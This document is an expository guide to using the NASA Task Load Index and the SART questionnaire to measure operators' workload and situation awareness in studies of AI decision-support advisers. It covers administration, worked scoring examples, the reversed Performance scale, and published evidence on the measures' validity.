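# Measuring workload and situation awareness in human-AI studies with the NASA Task Load Index and SART

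## What workload and situation awareness are, and why AI studies measure both

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) and the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) are short questionnaires that people fill in after a task. They use the NASA-TLX to rate how demanding the task was and SART to rate how well they understood what was going on. Both began in aviation research. Researchers now use them to study AI systems, often together and alongside eye tracking and heart rate measurements. Most of these systems are decision support systems, which detect, diagnose or recommend but leave the decision to a person.

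Suppose the flow of cooling water to a reactor in a chemical plant drops, and the control room operator gets forty alarms within a minute or so. On one screen, an AI adviser shows a failed cooling pump as a probable cause and recommends starting the standby pump. The operator starts it, and the temperature comes back down.

A researcher who logs only the outcome will record a success whether the operator traced the fault and used the adviser as confirmation or followed the recommendation with no idea what was wrong. The researcher also won't know whether the operator had attention to spare for a second fault or was at their limit. These differences don't affect the result this time, but they could well affect it when the adviser's diagnosis is wrong.

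Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen make the same point about pilots in *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance*. Two pilots can fly the same task equally well while one of them has much less mental capacity left over. As the task gets harder, both keep up their performance for a while, and then the pilot with less spare capacity starts to slip. Until then, their performance doesn't show which of them is closer to slipping. Past a certain load, both do badly however hard they try. A pilot can also win in air combat by chance, and Harris and his co-authors suggest that measuring situation awareness helps to tell competent pilots from lucky ones.

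### Workload

Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the cost a person incurs in reaching a particular level of performance. Their definition centres on the person rather than the task. In their view, workload emerges from the task's requirements, the circumstances in which someone does it, and that person's skills, behaviour and perceptions.

Workload is easy to confuse with the demands of the situation. In the control room, those demands include the forty alarms, the minutes available, the quality of the displays and anything else that goes wrong on the day, such as a faulty sensor or a slip by the operator. Workload is also different from performance, which is what the operator and the equipment achieve together. An engineer can count the alarms and time the recovery without learning what the operator's workload was. A veteran who recognises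 the pattern and a trainee who reads the alarms one by one face the same demands, and they may get the same result with very different workloads.

The experience of workload also changes what people do. According to Hart and Staveland, operators who consider their workload excessive may drop tasks, rush, or accept a lower standard, as if they were overloaded, even when the objective demands are low. Harris and colleagues say that people put in as much effort as they think the task requires, so an operator who has not noticed a problem at the plant may put in little effort and truthfully report that a 15-minute period was easy.

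Workload ratings are also hard to interpret because people understand the word "workload" differently. One person's rating may reflect how difficult the task was and another's how hard they tried, and Hart and Staveland note that nobody can tell which from the number alone. They therefore had people rate several possible sources of workload separately.

### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a changing situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The three parts come from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, whose 1995 definition Harris and colleagues describe as perhaps the dominant one. Endsley treats them as levels:

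1. Perception: the operator notices that the cooling flow has fallen and that the reactor temperature is rising.
2. Comprehension: the operator understands that a failed pump explains both readings, and that most of the forty alarms follow from it.
3. Projection: the operator expects the temperature to reach the automatic shutdown limit in about six minutes unless the standby pump starts.

In Endsley's model each level builds on the one below, so someone who has missed the flow reading will struggle to explain the temperature. But an AI adviser can display the conclusion, "cooling pump failed", to an operator who has not looked at the flow reading. That operator can then repeat the diagnosis without being able to check it.

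Some researchers doubt that situation awareness can be measured. In the opening commentary of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, the proceedings of a 1995 conference, Charles Billings of Ohio State University argued that situation awareness is an abstraction in the minds of the people who study it, and that nobody can measure an abstraction. He also warned against using it to explain errors, because such explanations tend to be circular. For example, a researcher might blame a missed fault on the operator's poor awareness, then cite the missed fault as evidence that awareness was poor.

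Billings still thought the subject was worth researching, and that investigators could study how people assess a situation and what they end up knowing about it. The warning about circularity means that researchers have to get their evidence about awareness from something other than the outcome.

In the same commentary, Billings discussed Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness, which is useful for judging AI support. Ideal awareness would match the real situation perfectly. Attainable awareness is the best that a perfect observer could manage with the information available, and actual awareness is what a real operator has. Billings suggested that if expert operators keep falling short of what is attainable, either the presentation of the information or their training is at fault. If the attainable level is too low, the operator cannot get the necessary information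 in a usable form, sometimes because a designer chose to withhold it. An AI adviser that displays a diagnosis but hides the readings behind it could create this problem, and training would not solve it.

### Why the two need reading together

Software that sorts a plant's alarms can free the operator's attention for working out what the plant is doing. But sorting the alarms may also have kept the operator informed. A person who no longer takes part in running a process loses track of its state, and is then slow or unable to step in when the automation fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

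Pilots worried about losing situation awareness when airlines introduced "glass cockpits", which had electronic displays and more automated flight management. One pilot recalls in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* that in the old cockpits "the workload was high but you were always aware of what's going on". That is one person's memory and does not establish that the older aircraft kept crews better informed. The paper argues that automation changed the workload problem without removing it. Crews who once had too much to do and keep track of now needed the discipline to oversee automated functions.

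So a fall in workload is ambiguous on its own. Harris and colleagues describe pilots in simulated air combat who had a poor grasp of the tactical situation and combined low workload with low performance. They did not know that they should have been working harder. Workload scores alone would have made these pilots look comfortable. The same chapter allows for the opposite case, in which a pilot works hard to stay informed, which raises workload but improves performance.

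Researchers also cannot measure one of the two and infer the other. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people operating unmanned vehicles in an inspection task for a space station. They measured workload through participants' own ratings and through performance on a secondary task, an extra job that people do worse as they run out of spare capacity. On average, awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased, roughly as one would expect if both draw on the same limited attention. But for half of the participants, awareness correlated with only one of the workload measures, and for another 30% it correlated with neither.

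Part of this may come from the measures rather than the people. Researchers call it dissociation when two measures of supposedly the same thing change differently, and the two workload measures here evidently did not always agree. Either way, the average relationship does not reliably describe any particular operator.

Suppose, then, that a study measures both, with the adviser and without it. Leaving aside the cases where nothing changes, four results are possible.

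| Effect of the adviser | Awareness rises | Awareness falls |
|---|---|---|
| Workload falls | The adviser has probably taken over work that was getting in the way of understanding. | The operator may be out of the loop, or may not realise how much the situation demands. |
| Workload rises | The operator may be working to stay informed, for example by checking the diagnosis against the readings. | The adviser may be one more thing to attend to, at the expense of the plant itself. |

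If a study measured only workload, lower workload with lower awareness would look like a success. Yet it is arguably the most dangerous of the four results, since nobody involved feels that anything is wrong. Higher workload with higher awareness would look like a failure, which may be right for a system that people use throughout a twelve-hour shift but wrong for one that they need for ten minutes a year.

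The interpretations in the table are likely but not certain. Workload and awareness might both fall because the scenario with the adviser was duller, and workload might rise only because the operators had not yet learned the new screen. Performance data and records of where the operators looked and what they did help to separate these explanations.

### The questionnaires and what makes a measure good

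Sandra Hart, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Lowell Staveland, at San Jose State University, developed the NASA-TLX over several years in the 1980s and published it in 1988. They drew on 16 experiments, from simple mental and manual control tasks to aircraft simulations, in which people rated ten factors that might contribute to workload. They reduced the ten to six: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration.

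SART came from British military aviation research shortly afterwards. R. M. Taylor presented it as a tool for designing aircrew systems at a NATO symposium in Copenhagen in October 1989. NATO's Advisory Group for Aerospace Research and Development (AGARD) published the proceedings, *Situational Awareness in Aerospace Operations*, the following April. The organisers were concerned that combat was becoming more complex and that pilots were being shown more information. SART combines ratings of the demand on a person's attention, the supply of attention and the person's understanding into a score. In the same session, Endsley presented a method for measuring pilots' awareness objectively, so the debate over whether to ask people about their awareness or test it dates back to SART's introduction.

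Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. For example, if an operator handles two equally hard alarm scenarios on consecutive days, in the same state and with the same equipment, the two workload ratings should be close.

Validity is how well a measure reflects what it is said to measure. A reliable measure is not necessarily valid. An operator who is equally confident every day will rate their awareness very consistently, whatever they know about the plant. Validity is especially hard to establish for workload because, as Hart and Staveland acknowledge, workload has no physical unit, no clear zero, and no "actual" value to compare a rating with.

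Sensitivity is how readily a measure responds to real differences. It matters most when a study finds no difference in workload, because either the adviser had no effect or the measure was not sensitive enough to detect it. Harris and colleagues report that measures derived from the heart's electrical signal detect only fairly large differences in workload, and that rating scales were more sensitive.

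Diagnosticity is how well a measure identifies the source of workload. A single overall rating might show that an AI adviser made the work harder, while separate ratings might show that time pressure fell but frustration rose, which gives the designer a specific problem to fix. Separate ratings take more time and effort to complete, and people cannot reasonably fill in a long form during an emergency.

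The usefulness of a score also depends on what it is compared with. Hart and Staveland found that people give the same task widely different ratings, but are quite consistent in how they rank tasks and reasonably consistent in how far apart they rate them. This favours a within-subjects design, in which the same people work with and without the adviser, over a between-subjects design, in which one group has the adviser and another does not.

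For example, suppose operator A rates workload at 70 without the adviser and 55 with it, while operator B, who gives lower ratings to everything, rates it at 40 and 25. Comparing each operator's own two ratings shows a drop of 15 points for both. If A worked only without the adviser and B only with it, workload would appear to drop by 45 points. If they swapped conditions, it would appear to rise by 15. Random assignment evens out such differences in large groups, but a plant may have only a dozen operators available.

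When a study compares people with themselves, an operator who has already been through the pump failure will not be surprised by it again. The researcher therefore needs scenarios that differ in content but match in difficulty, and has to vary which condition comes first. Sometimes the researcher has to use separate groups, for example when weeks of training with the adviser change how people read the plant even after the adviser is switched off.

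## Giving and scoring the NASA-TLX

Filling in the NASA-TLX takes a participant about three minutes. Hart and Staveland report less than a minute for the six ratings and no more than two for the 15 comparisons that supply the importance weights. Most of the researcher's work comes before and after that:

1. Define the task that the participant will rate.
2. Explain the scales and let the participant practise.
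3. Collect the six ratings.
4. Collect the 15 comparisons, if the study uses weights.
5. Compute the score.

### Defining the task

The questions refer to "the task", so the participant has to know where it starts and stops. For the operator with the failed cooling pump, it might run from the first alarm until the standby pump starts, or until the reactor temperature is steady again. The shorter period leaves out the minutes the operator spends watching to see whether the repair worked. Either period is fine if everyone rates the same one in every condition.

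An AI adviser makes it harder to tell which work the ratings should cover. The operator also has to read the recommendation, check it against the plant's readings and sometimes overrule it. One operator may count all of that as the task, while another may think of the task as the diagnosis, which the adviser did, and rate only what was left over. The second operator's ratings would be lower even if both had done the same work, which would make the adviser look more helpful than it was.

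A study that asks whether an adviser relieves its user has to count the work that the adviser creates. Reading, checking and correcting therefore belong in the task. So does waiting, if the system takes a few minutes to answer and the operator is still responsible for the plant. A researcher could read out something like this before the ratings:

> Please rate everything you did from the first alarm until the temperature was steady. If you had the adviser, include waiting for, reading, checking, and correcting or ignoring its messages. Do not include the training or these questionnaires.

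The wording of the questions can also help. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a study of how people judge the benefits of AI on simple tasks, asked "How mentally demanding was completing the task for you?" The words "for you" direct participants to their own share of the load rather than the task's general difficulty.

Researchers interested in how demanding it is to check the advice can have participants rate that part separately. The manual that NASA issued with its first computer version of the questionnaire allows for ratings after segments of a task as well as after the whole task. An operator could then give one set of ratings for finding the fault and another for checking the advice, though this would take an extra minute and interrupt the task.

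### Briefing the participant

In NASA's procedure, participants read the definitions of the six scales and a page of instructions. They then practise on a few tasks to develop a consistent way of using the scales before data collection starts. They keep the definitions beside them throughout. According to the instructions, participants should consider each scale individually, and workload may come from the task, the effort they put in, or how they felt about it.

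Participants in an online study also need the scale definitions, because nobody is in the room to answer their questions. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, gave the definitions as help text in an online survey, and one participant still reported being confused by the scale names. They recommend showing the definitions on screen wherever the scales appear.

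### The six ratings

The six scales are called subscales. Three cover the demands of the task, and the other three cover how the person responded and how the task went.

| Subscale | Low end (0) | High end (100) | What the participant rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental Demand | Low | High | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required |
| Physical Demand | Low | High | How much pushing, pulling, turning and other physical activity it required |
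| Temporal Demand | Low | High | How much time pressure they felt from the pace of events |
| Performance | Good | Poor | How successful they were in meeting the goals of the task, and how satisfied they were with that |
| Effort | Low | High | How hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to perform as they did |
| Frustration | Low | High | How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt |

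Participants often ask how Mental Demand differs from Effort. Mental Demand is how much mental work the task required, whereas Effort is how hard the person worked. An operator who gives up on half of the alarms could truthfully rate Mental Demand high and Effort low.

In the standard version, the participant marks a line divided into 20 equal intervals, with a label at each end and no numbers. The researcher converts the mark to a value from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Hart and Staveland recommended 10 to 20 steps because people don't make finer distinctions.

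Many studies use shorter scales, which works if the researcher converts the scores properly. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a study of robots that help people with dementia manage their medication, used ratings from 1 to 10. It converted the average by subtracting 1, dividing by 9 and multiplying by 100, so that 1 became 0 and 10 became 100. Multiplying the average by 10 would have made the lowest possible score 10.

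Researchers who study desk work often drop Physical Demand. In *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020) dropped it for hospital staff reading patient monitors. In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) tested this using ratings from over 700 simulator missions. Physical Demand averaged only 14, and a raw score without it ranked the missions almost exactly as the full raw score did, with a correlation of .98.

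However, dropping it raises the scores. Based on the averages that Mansikka and Virtanen report, the mean raw score would rise from 43 to about 49 with nothing else changed, so a five-item score shouldn't be compared with six-item scores from other studies. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, adds that anyone who removes or redefines subscales has to show that the new version is valid. Asking all six questions takes a few more seconds and lets researchers decide later whether to drop the item.

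### The fifteen comparisons

Only the weighted score needs the pairwise comparisons. The participant sees every possible pair of subscales, 15 in all, in random order. For each pair, such as Effort and Temporal Demand, they pick the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. A subscale's weight is the number of times they picked it, from 0 to 5. Each participant's six weights add up to 15, which is a useful check on the data file.

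Weights and ratings can differ widely. In one of Hart and Staveland's experiments, participants who controlled an unstable moving target chose physical demand as the main source of workload but rated its level at only 26.

A participant doesn't have to repeat the comparisons after every trial. NASA's researchers used one set of weights for many versions of a target acquisition task, because separate sets made the scores only slightly more sensitive. They would not have used those weights for a memory task.

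NASA's materials differ on when to collect the weights. According to the manual, the exact timing is not critical as long as participants have had some experience of the task. Hart describes collecting the weights at the beginning of a study, based on each person's own definition of workload. In the guide to NASA's iOS app, participants make the comparisons that determine the weights just before they give the ratings.

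It seems better to ask for the weights after the task, and about that task specifically. In an earlier version of the scale, Hart and Staveland based the weights on people's general idea of workload and found that the scores were not sensitive enough. The app's order is fine if participants open the app after they finish the task.

### Computing the score

The two formulas are:

- Weighted TLX = the sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15
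- Raw TLX = the sum of the ratings ÷ 6

Both are valid only if such ratings can be meaningfully averaged, which *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions.

Suppose the operator gives these answers after the pump failure:

| Subscale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental Demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical Demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal Demand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
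| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Total | 290 | 15 | 910 |

The weighted score is 910 ÷ 15 = 60.7 and the raw score is 290 ÷ 6 = 48.3. Much of the gap comes from Physical Demand, which has a sixth of the weight in the raw score and none in the weighted score. Without it, the raw score would be 56.

The weights in this example are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, as they will be for anyone who answers consistently. The item chosen over all the others gets 5, the next gets 4, and so on. The weights therefore rank the items without showing how far apart they are. Mental demand counts for a third of this operator's score whether it was by far the main source of workload or only just ahead of time pressure. An operator also can't weight all six items equally, because each would need a weight of 2.5.

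Collecting a second set of weights for the condition with the adviser can also distort the comparison. Suppose the operator gives the same six ratings again but now considers frustration more important than time pressure, so the weights of those two swap. The weighted score drops from 60.7 to 57.7. When comparing conditions with and without an adviser, it is safer to collect one set of weights and apply it to both.

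### When Performance gets turned round

Five of the subscales run from low to high. Performance runs from good to poor, so a high number means the person thinks they did badly. Hart and Staveland set it up this way because better performance usually goes with lower workload, so a higher rating on any of the six subscales generally indicates higher workload. But many people expect a high number to mean they did well.

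If the operator in the example means to rate their performance 40, slightly better than the middle of the scale, but reads the scale backwards, they mark 60. The weighted score then rises from 60.7 to 63.3 (950 ÷ 15), and the raw score rises from 48.3 to 51.7 (310 ÷ 6).

The error can be much larger than three points, because it grows with how well people think they performed. An operator who means 10 on the performance scale but marks 90 adds more than 13 points to their raw score.

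The error can also reverse a result. Suppose the adviser improves the operator's performance rating from 40 to 20 and changes nothing else. The raw score should fall by 3.3 points. If the operator misreads the scale both times, they will mark 60 and then 80, and the raw score will rise by 3.3 points. The adviser will then appear to increase workload even though it helped the operator perform better.

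In the 1980s, NASA was already telling participants in its instructions that the order of the Performance scale "has been confusing for some people". *Tipping the Scales* (Taylor, 2026), a doctoral dissertation on the questionnaire's design, found that the reversed scale still contributes to confusion and wrong answers. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo suspect the reversal is why their participants' Performance ratings varied so much.

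Researchers make the same mistake when they score the answers. *Framework for Electroencephalography-based Evaluation of User Experience* (2016) describes a Performance item that ran from 1 for good to 9 for poor, so it didn't need reversing. The analysts report reversing it anyway before averaging. After that reversal, a perfect performance rating would alone add 0.17 to the average on a scale from 0 to 1, yet their easiest condition averaged only 0.11, so the mistake may be only in the write-up.

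*Assist-As-Needed* may have the opposite problem. Participants rated how successful they were from 1 (low) to 10 (high), and the paper describes averaging all six items without mentioning that this one was reversed. If it wasn't, greater success raised the workload score.

The Performance item needs reversing only if a high number means success, and then only once. *The efficiency-gain illusion* had participants rate their success from very low to very high and reversed the answers before averaging. *Just Like This* (2026), a study of computer graphics interfaces, set up every slider so that higher numbers meant more workload, with Performance going from 0 for perfect to 100 for failed, so no item needed reversing. "Perfect" and "failed" are probably also harder to misread than "good" and "poor".

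During practice, the researcher can ask participants to rate a task they obviously failed and see which end of the scale they mark. If someone marks 90 after a flawless run in the study itself, it is best to ask right away what they meant. Reversing suspicious answers weeks later is much harder to justify, since some people are hard on themselves.

### Whose performance it is

The Performance question asks how successful "you" were. If the adviser found the fault and the operator only started the pump, one operator could mark 10 because the plant is safe, while another could mark 70 because they never understood what had happened. That difference alone would separate their raw scores by ten points.

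The joint result is a reasonable thing to rate because it is what matters to the plant, it is easy to explain, and the operator can judge it in the same way with and without the adviser. But rating it gives the operator credit for the adviser's work, so a more accurate adviser would lower the workload score even if the operator had as much to do as before.

Rating only the operator's own part avoids this and fits better with the idea of workload as a cost to a person. But people may find it hard to separate their part from the adviser's. On balance, it seems better to ask about the operator's own part and to tell them what that part is:

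> For Performance, rate how well you did your own job, which was to work out what was wrong and decide what to do. If you had the adviser, your job also included judging whether to follow it. Do not rate how well the adviser did.

Putting this in the instructions leaves the question unchanged. The researcher can then ask about the joint result in a separate question and keep the answer out of the score. *Just Like This*, for example, also had participants rate how tired their arms and hands were, and reported those ratings separately from the raw TLX.

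Another option is to replace the question. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, replaced Performance with Performance Monitoring Demand and Frustration with Emotional Demand. Their statistical analysis favoured the new version. The monitoring item seems well suited to people who spend their time checking an AI system, but scores from the altered questionnaire are not comparable with ordinary NASA-TLX scores.

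### Raw or weighted

Weights are meant to account for differences in what people mean by workload and in what makes each task demanding. In the data Hart and Staveland used to develop the questionnaire, weighted scores varied less from person to person than single overall ratings did, with unweighted averages in between.

Hart reviewed 550 studies that used or discussed the NASA-TLX, 29 of which compared raw and weighted scores. The raw score was more sensitive than the weighted score in some studies, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in others, so Hart suggested that researchers could use either.

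In Mansikka and Virtanen's fighter simulator data, the weighted scores averaged 47.0 and the raw scores 43.2. The missions ranked similarly on both, and Mansikka and Virtanen concluded that weighting added little for ranking them. Their pilots assigned weights by a different method from the standard 15 comparisons, so this is only indirect evidence about the standard procedure.

Said and colleagues provide good evidence that raw scores vary with the factors that should affect them. They pooled 1,160 questionnaires from 128 anaesthesia and intensive care staff, who had looked briefly at patient monitors or blood-clotting results and then had to say what was wrong. Scores were higher when the researchers distracted people with arithmetic, and lower when people answered correctly or felt confident. Senior doctors gave lower scores than junior ones. As the researchers had expected, men's and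 women's scores did not differ. But they collected no weights, so they can't tell whether a weighted score would have done better.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo measured how much work the weighting adds for participants. People did a small chart-reading task, rated it with one version of the NASA-TLX, and then used a full NASA-TLX to rate the task of filling in the first form. Adding the comparisons to the ratings raised the median time from 81 to 156 seconds and median frustration from 40 to 70.

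For people who did the full version, the weighted score for the chart-reading task was 65 and the raw score from the same ratings was 52. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo see this as a reason to keep the weights, which they say bring out what people found important. The two groups had only 17 people, so the numbers are rough. Showing all 15 pairs on one page might be less annoying, but only three people tried that.

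The choice between raw and weighted scores can change a study's conclusion. Suppose the adviser lowers the operator's Temporal Demand from 60 to 40 but raises Frustration from 45 to 65 because its messages are irritating. The raw score stays at 48.3, but the weighted score falls from 60.7 to 56.7 because this operator gave Temporal Demand much more weight than Frustration.

The raw score is a sensible default when the same people do the same kind of task with and without an adviser. It is quicker, and nobody has shown that weights reliably improve it. Weights are more useful when the tasks differ in kind or when the researcher wants to know what people consider the main source of workload. Researchers should choose between raw and weighted scores before they see the data, so that they can't pick the one that makes the adviser look better. They should also report the six ratings separately,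 because an overall score can hide a drop in time pressure that is offset by a rise in frustration.

### When to ask

Researchers usually collect ratings right after each trial, because people can report directly only on what is still fresh in memory. As Hart and Staveland point out, each moment of an experience replaces the one before. An operator who rates a two-hour session once at the end has to mentally average a quiet first hour and a frantic ten minutes, and researchers don't know how people do this averaging.

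Rating each trial interrupts the session and has to fit around any eye or heart recording. With eight trials, the six ratings per trial take about eight minutes in total, which is usually acceptable.

If the session cannot be interrupted, the operator can watch a recording afterwards and give ratings each time it is paused. NASA cites a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation in which ratings given this way correlated highly with those given at the time. Rating from a recording is much better than relying on memory alone, though it takes about as long as the original session.

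Ratings also depend on the scenarios that came before. A moderate scenario may seem easy after a very hard one, which Hart lists as a known problem with the method. Varying the order of the scenarios keeps this effect from always favouring the same condition.

### Paper, speech or screen

Participants can give their ratings on paper, aloud or on a computer. Hart and Staveland compared these methods using easy and hard versions of three tasks: acquiring a target, grammatical reasoning and tracking an unstable target. Computer ratings averaged 2 points higher than spoken ratings and 7 points higher than paper ratings. The pattern across tasks was nearly the same for all three methods, with correlations of .96 between computer and speech, .95 between speech and paper, and .94 between computer and paper.

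They repeated the study four weeks later. Average ratings had not changed significantly in any format, and ratings from the two rounds correlated at .83, which is fairly good reliability for a questionnaire about a passing experience. But the tasks were simple, and participants had already practised them until they stopped improving. Operators who are still learning to use an adviser may well be less consistent.

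The 7-point difference matters if a study mixes formats. For example, if operators rate the old control room on paper and the new one on the tablet that came with the adviser, the adviser could appear to add 7 points of workload that were due to the tablet. A study can compare conditions using any format, as long as it uses the same one throughout. Taylor also found that the response format and the rounding of answers affect the distribution of ratings, so a report should state both.

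Spoken ratings are convenient when the operator's hands and eyes are busy, but Hart and Staveland considered them the least desirable format because people who have to say a number for Performance are especially likely to get the scale's direction wrong. On a screen, participants should not be able to submit the slider's starting position as a rating without moving it. NASA's first computer version prevented this by requiring them to move the pointer before they could enter a rating.

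### Using a reference task

People rate a task by comparing it with others they remember, which vary from person to person. A reference task gives everyone the same task to compare against. For example, every operator could handle the same routine valve fault before the study, and the researcher could ask them to rate the later scenarios with that fault in mind.

The idea of a reference task came from the researcher Daniel Gopher. Different tasks are demanding for different reasons, so one reference task cannot serve for all kinds of work, although Gopher first hoped it could. Hart and Staveland therefore advise choosing one that has elements in common with the tasks in the study.

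A reference task is most useful when separate groups work with and without the adviser. If everyone works in both conditions, a few practice scenarios that show the range of difficulty may be enough. But a reference task ties the scores to the chosen scenario, which makes them harder to compare with scores from other studies.

### Reading a score against published ones

A score of 60.7 is hard to interpret on its own, but one way to put it in context is to compare it with scores from other studies. It does not mean 60.7% of the workload a person can bear, and 50 is not a normal or healthy level.

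*How High is High?* (Grier, 2015) is a meta-analysis of overall NASA-TLX scores. Readers can use it to compare a score with published ones by finding its percentile, the share of published scores that are lower. Collections from a single field allow a closer comparison. Hertzum (2021), for example, reviewed published scores to establish how much workload clinicians experience.

Comparing a weighted score with a published raw score can mislead. The fighter missions that Mansikka and Virtanen studied had an average raw score of 43.2. The operator in the example had a raw score of 48.3 for the pump failure, about 5 points higher. The operator's weighted score of 60.7 comes from the same six ratings but is more than 17 points above the fighter average. Before comparing, a reader should check that the published scores used the same formula, the same six items and the same direction for Performance.

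The published figures are also mostly group averages, which vary less than individual scores, so a single operator scoring 75 is less unusual than a study averaging 75.

A very high percentile means only that most published scores are lower, not that anyone is overloaded, and some of those lower scores may also come from tasks that were too demanding. Engineers would like a "redline", a score above which workload is too high. Hart found that few studies had proposed one for the NASA-TLX, and she thought researchers were a long way from one that would hold across tasks, because people's ratings are relative.

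A plant could instead look for a local limit by making its own scenarios harder step by step and noting the ratings at which operators start to miss alarms or act too late. The limit would apply only to those operators, those scenarios and that version of the questionnaire, and the plant would have to check it again after installing an adviser.

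## What a NASA-TLX score can and cannot show

A NASA-TLX score can usually show that the same people found one version of a task more demanding than another. It is much weaker evidence of how much more work they could have handled or whether the load was too high. These limits come partly from how Hart and Staveland built and tested the questionnaire.

### The original evidence

To choose the NASA-TLX scales, Hart and Staveland pooled 3,461 sets of ratings from 247 people in their 16 experiments. Participants had rated overall workload and nine possible sources of it. Together, the nine sources accounted for 73% of the variance in overall workload, and task difficulty alone accounted for 69%. The other eight therefore added little to predicting overall workload and were useful mainly for showing where it came from.

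Hart and Staveland limited the NASA-TLX to six scales so that people could give ratings during real operations. They merged mental and physical effort into one scale, which they called "an arbitrary decision". They dropped fatigue because it had little to do with rated workload, although most of the 16 experiments had not set out to vary it. An operator worn out by the tenth hour of a shift therefore has no scale for reporting fatigue. Hart and Staveland also split task difficulty into Mental Demand and Physical Demand. Nobody had rated either one in those experiments, so the final set of six needed a new test.

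For that test, six men did 13 tasks, repeating each at least eight times. The tasks included mental arithmetic, memory search, tracking a moving target and a simulation called POPCORN, in which an operator decides which waiting jobs to hand to automatic systems. The six ratings accounted for 78% to 90% of the variance in overall workload, depending on the type of task.

Those percentages come from a regression, not from the NASA-TLX score itself. The regression weights the six ratings to predict the overall rating as closely as possible. The best weights varied by type of task, with Physical Demand counting for much more in manual control than in purely mental work. A NASA-TLX score uses equal weights or the participant's own, so it may match the overall rating less closely.

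A bigger problem is that the same person gave the six ratings and the overall one, about the same experience at about the same time. An operator who dislikes the adviser may rate everything high, and one who doesn't want to appear to be struggling may rate everything low. In both cases the six ratings will agree with the overall one. The agreement shows that the six ratings cover most of what people mean by "workload", but not that any of the ratings reflect how demanding the task was for them.

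The six ratings also overlap. Mental Demand and Effort correlated at .76, so they shared more than half of their variance. A demanding task usually makes people work hard. If both ratings fall when operators get an adviser, the two drops are closer to one finding than two.

Better evidence of validity comes from making a task harder and seeing whether the ratings rise. In POPCORN, people's average points ranged from 700 in the easiest version to 200 in the hardest, and average workload ranged from 47 to 73. Once people had practised a task until they stopped improving, their workload ratings also stopped changing. Said and colleagues' finding that distraction raised hospital staff's workload scores is the same kind of evidence, from many more people.

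Even this evidence has a weakness, because participants can often tell which version is supposed to be harder. In a study of an AI adviser, they know when they have the adviser, and they may guess that the researchers hope it helps.

### Comparisons with other workload questionnaires

In *Comparison of Four Subjective Workload Rating Scales*, Hill, Iavecchia and colleagues (1992) compared the NASA-TLX with a single rating of overall workload, the Modified Cooper-Harper scale, and the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT), in which people rate time load, mental effort and stress as low, medium or high. *Evaluation of Subjective Mental Workload* (Rubio, Díaz and colleagues, 2004) reports that the NASA-TLX was the most sensitive of the four in that comparison and the single rating came second. A researcher who needs only a total score may therefore lose little by asking for a single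 rating.

Rubio and colleagues compared three workload measures with 36 psychology students in Madrid. Twelve filled in the NASA-TLX, twelve SWAT, and twelve the Workload Profile, in which people rate how much of their attention went to each of eight kinds of processing, such as spatial or verbal. All the students memorised two or four letters, steered a cursor along a wide or narrow path, and then did both tasks together in all four combinations.

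Rubio and colleagues found that the NASA-TLX correlated at .98 with SWAT and .99 with the Workload Profile, and concluded that all three questionnaires assess the same thing. But each student filled in only one of them, so the correlations compare groups' average scores for the eight conditions. Averaging removes most of the differences between people, and the conditions ranged from remembering two letters to steering along a narrow path while remembering four. Almost any reasonable measure would have put them in a similar order. The correlations show that different groups ranked very different tasks alike, but not that a person who scores high on one questionnaire would score high on another.

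Only the Workload Profile showed a significant difference between memorising two letters and four when students did nothing else, so it seemed the most sensitive measure. However, all three groups responded slightly faster with four letters, probably because everyone had already practised on the two-letter task. Four letters may not have taken the students much more effort, in which case there was no important difference for the NASA-TLX to detect.

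### A less favourable test

In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) tested the questionnaire on a task from human-computer interaction (HCI) research. They analysed data from 98 people recruited online, who typed sentences using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up in turn, and participants pressed the bar when the group they needed was lit. Each group stayed lit for one second in the slow version and half a second in the fast version.

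Each participant typed in two rounds, using only one of the two speeds. After each round, they filled in the raw TLX and the Multiple Resources Questionnaire (MRQ). The MRQ has 17 items on how much a task required particular processes, such as short-term memory or recognising words.

People using the fast version needed about 11.8 steps of the moving light per character, compared with 5.6 in the slow version, so Babaei and colleagues considered it clearly harder. But the average raw TLX score was lower for the fast version (48) than for the slow one (52), and the difference was not statistically significant. MRQ scores did not differ significantly either. The two questionnaires correlated at only .23, and a factor analysis, which groups items that vary together, put all the NASA-TLX items in one group and the MRQ items in others.

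These results are a useful warning, but there are several reasons not to read them as showing that the NASA-TLX fails on computer tasks:

- Nobody experienced both speeds, so participants had nothing to compare their version with. Babaei and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scales prone to insensitivity.
- Scores varied a lot within each group. With about 49 people per group, the study could reliably have detected only a difference of roughly ten points.
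- Only 100 of the 188 people who started the study finished it. If people who struggled with the fast version were more likely to quit, the remaining ratings would be too low.
- The fast version may not have been much more costly. It took twice as many steps, but each step took half as long, so both groups averaged between five and a half and six seconds per character.

The correlation with the MRQ is also low partly because several MRQ items, such as recognising faces or using one's voice, have little to do with pressing a space bar.

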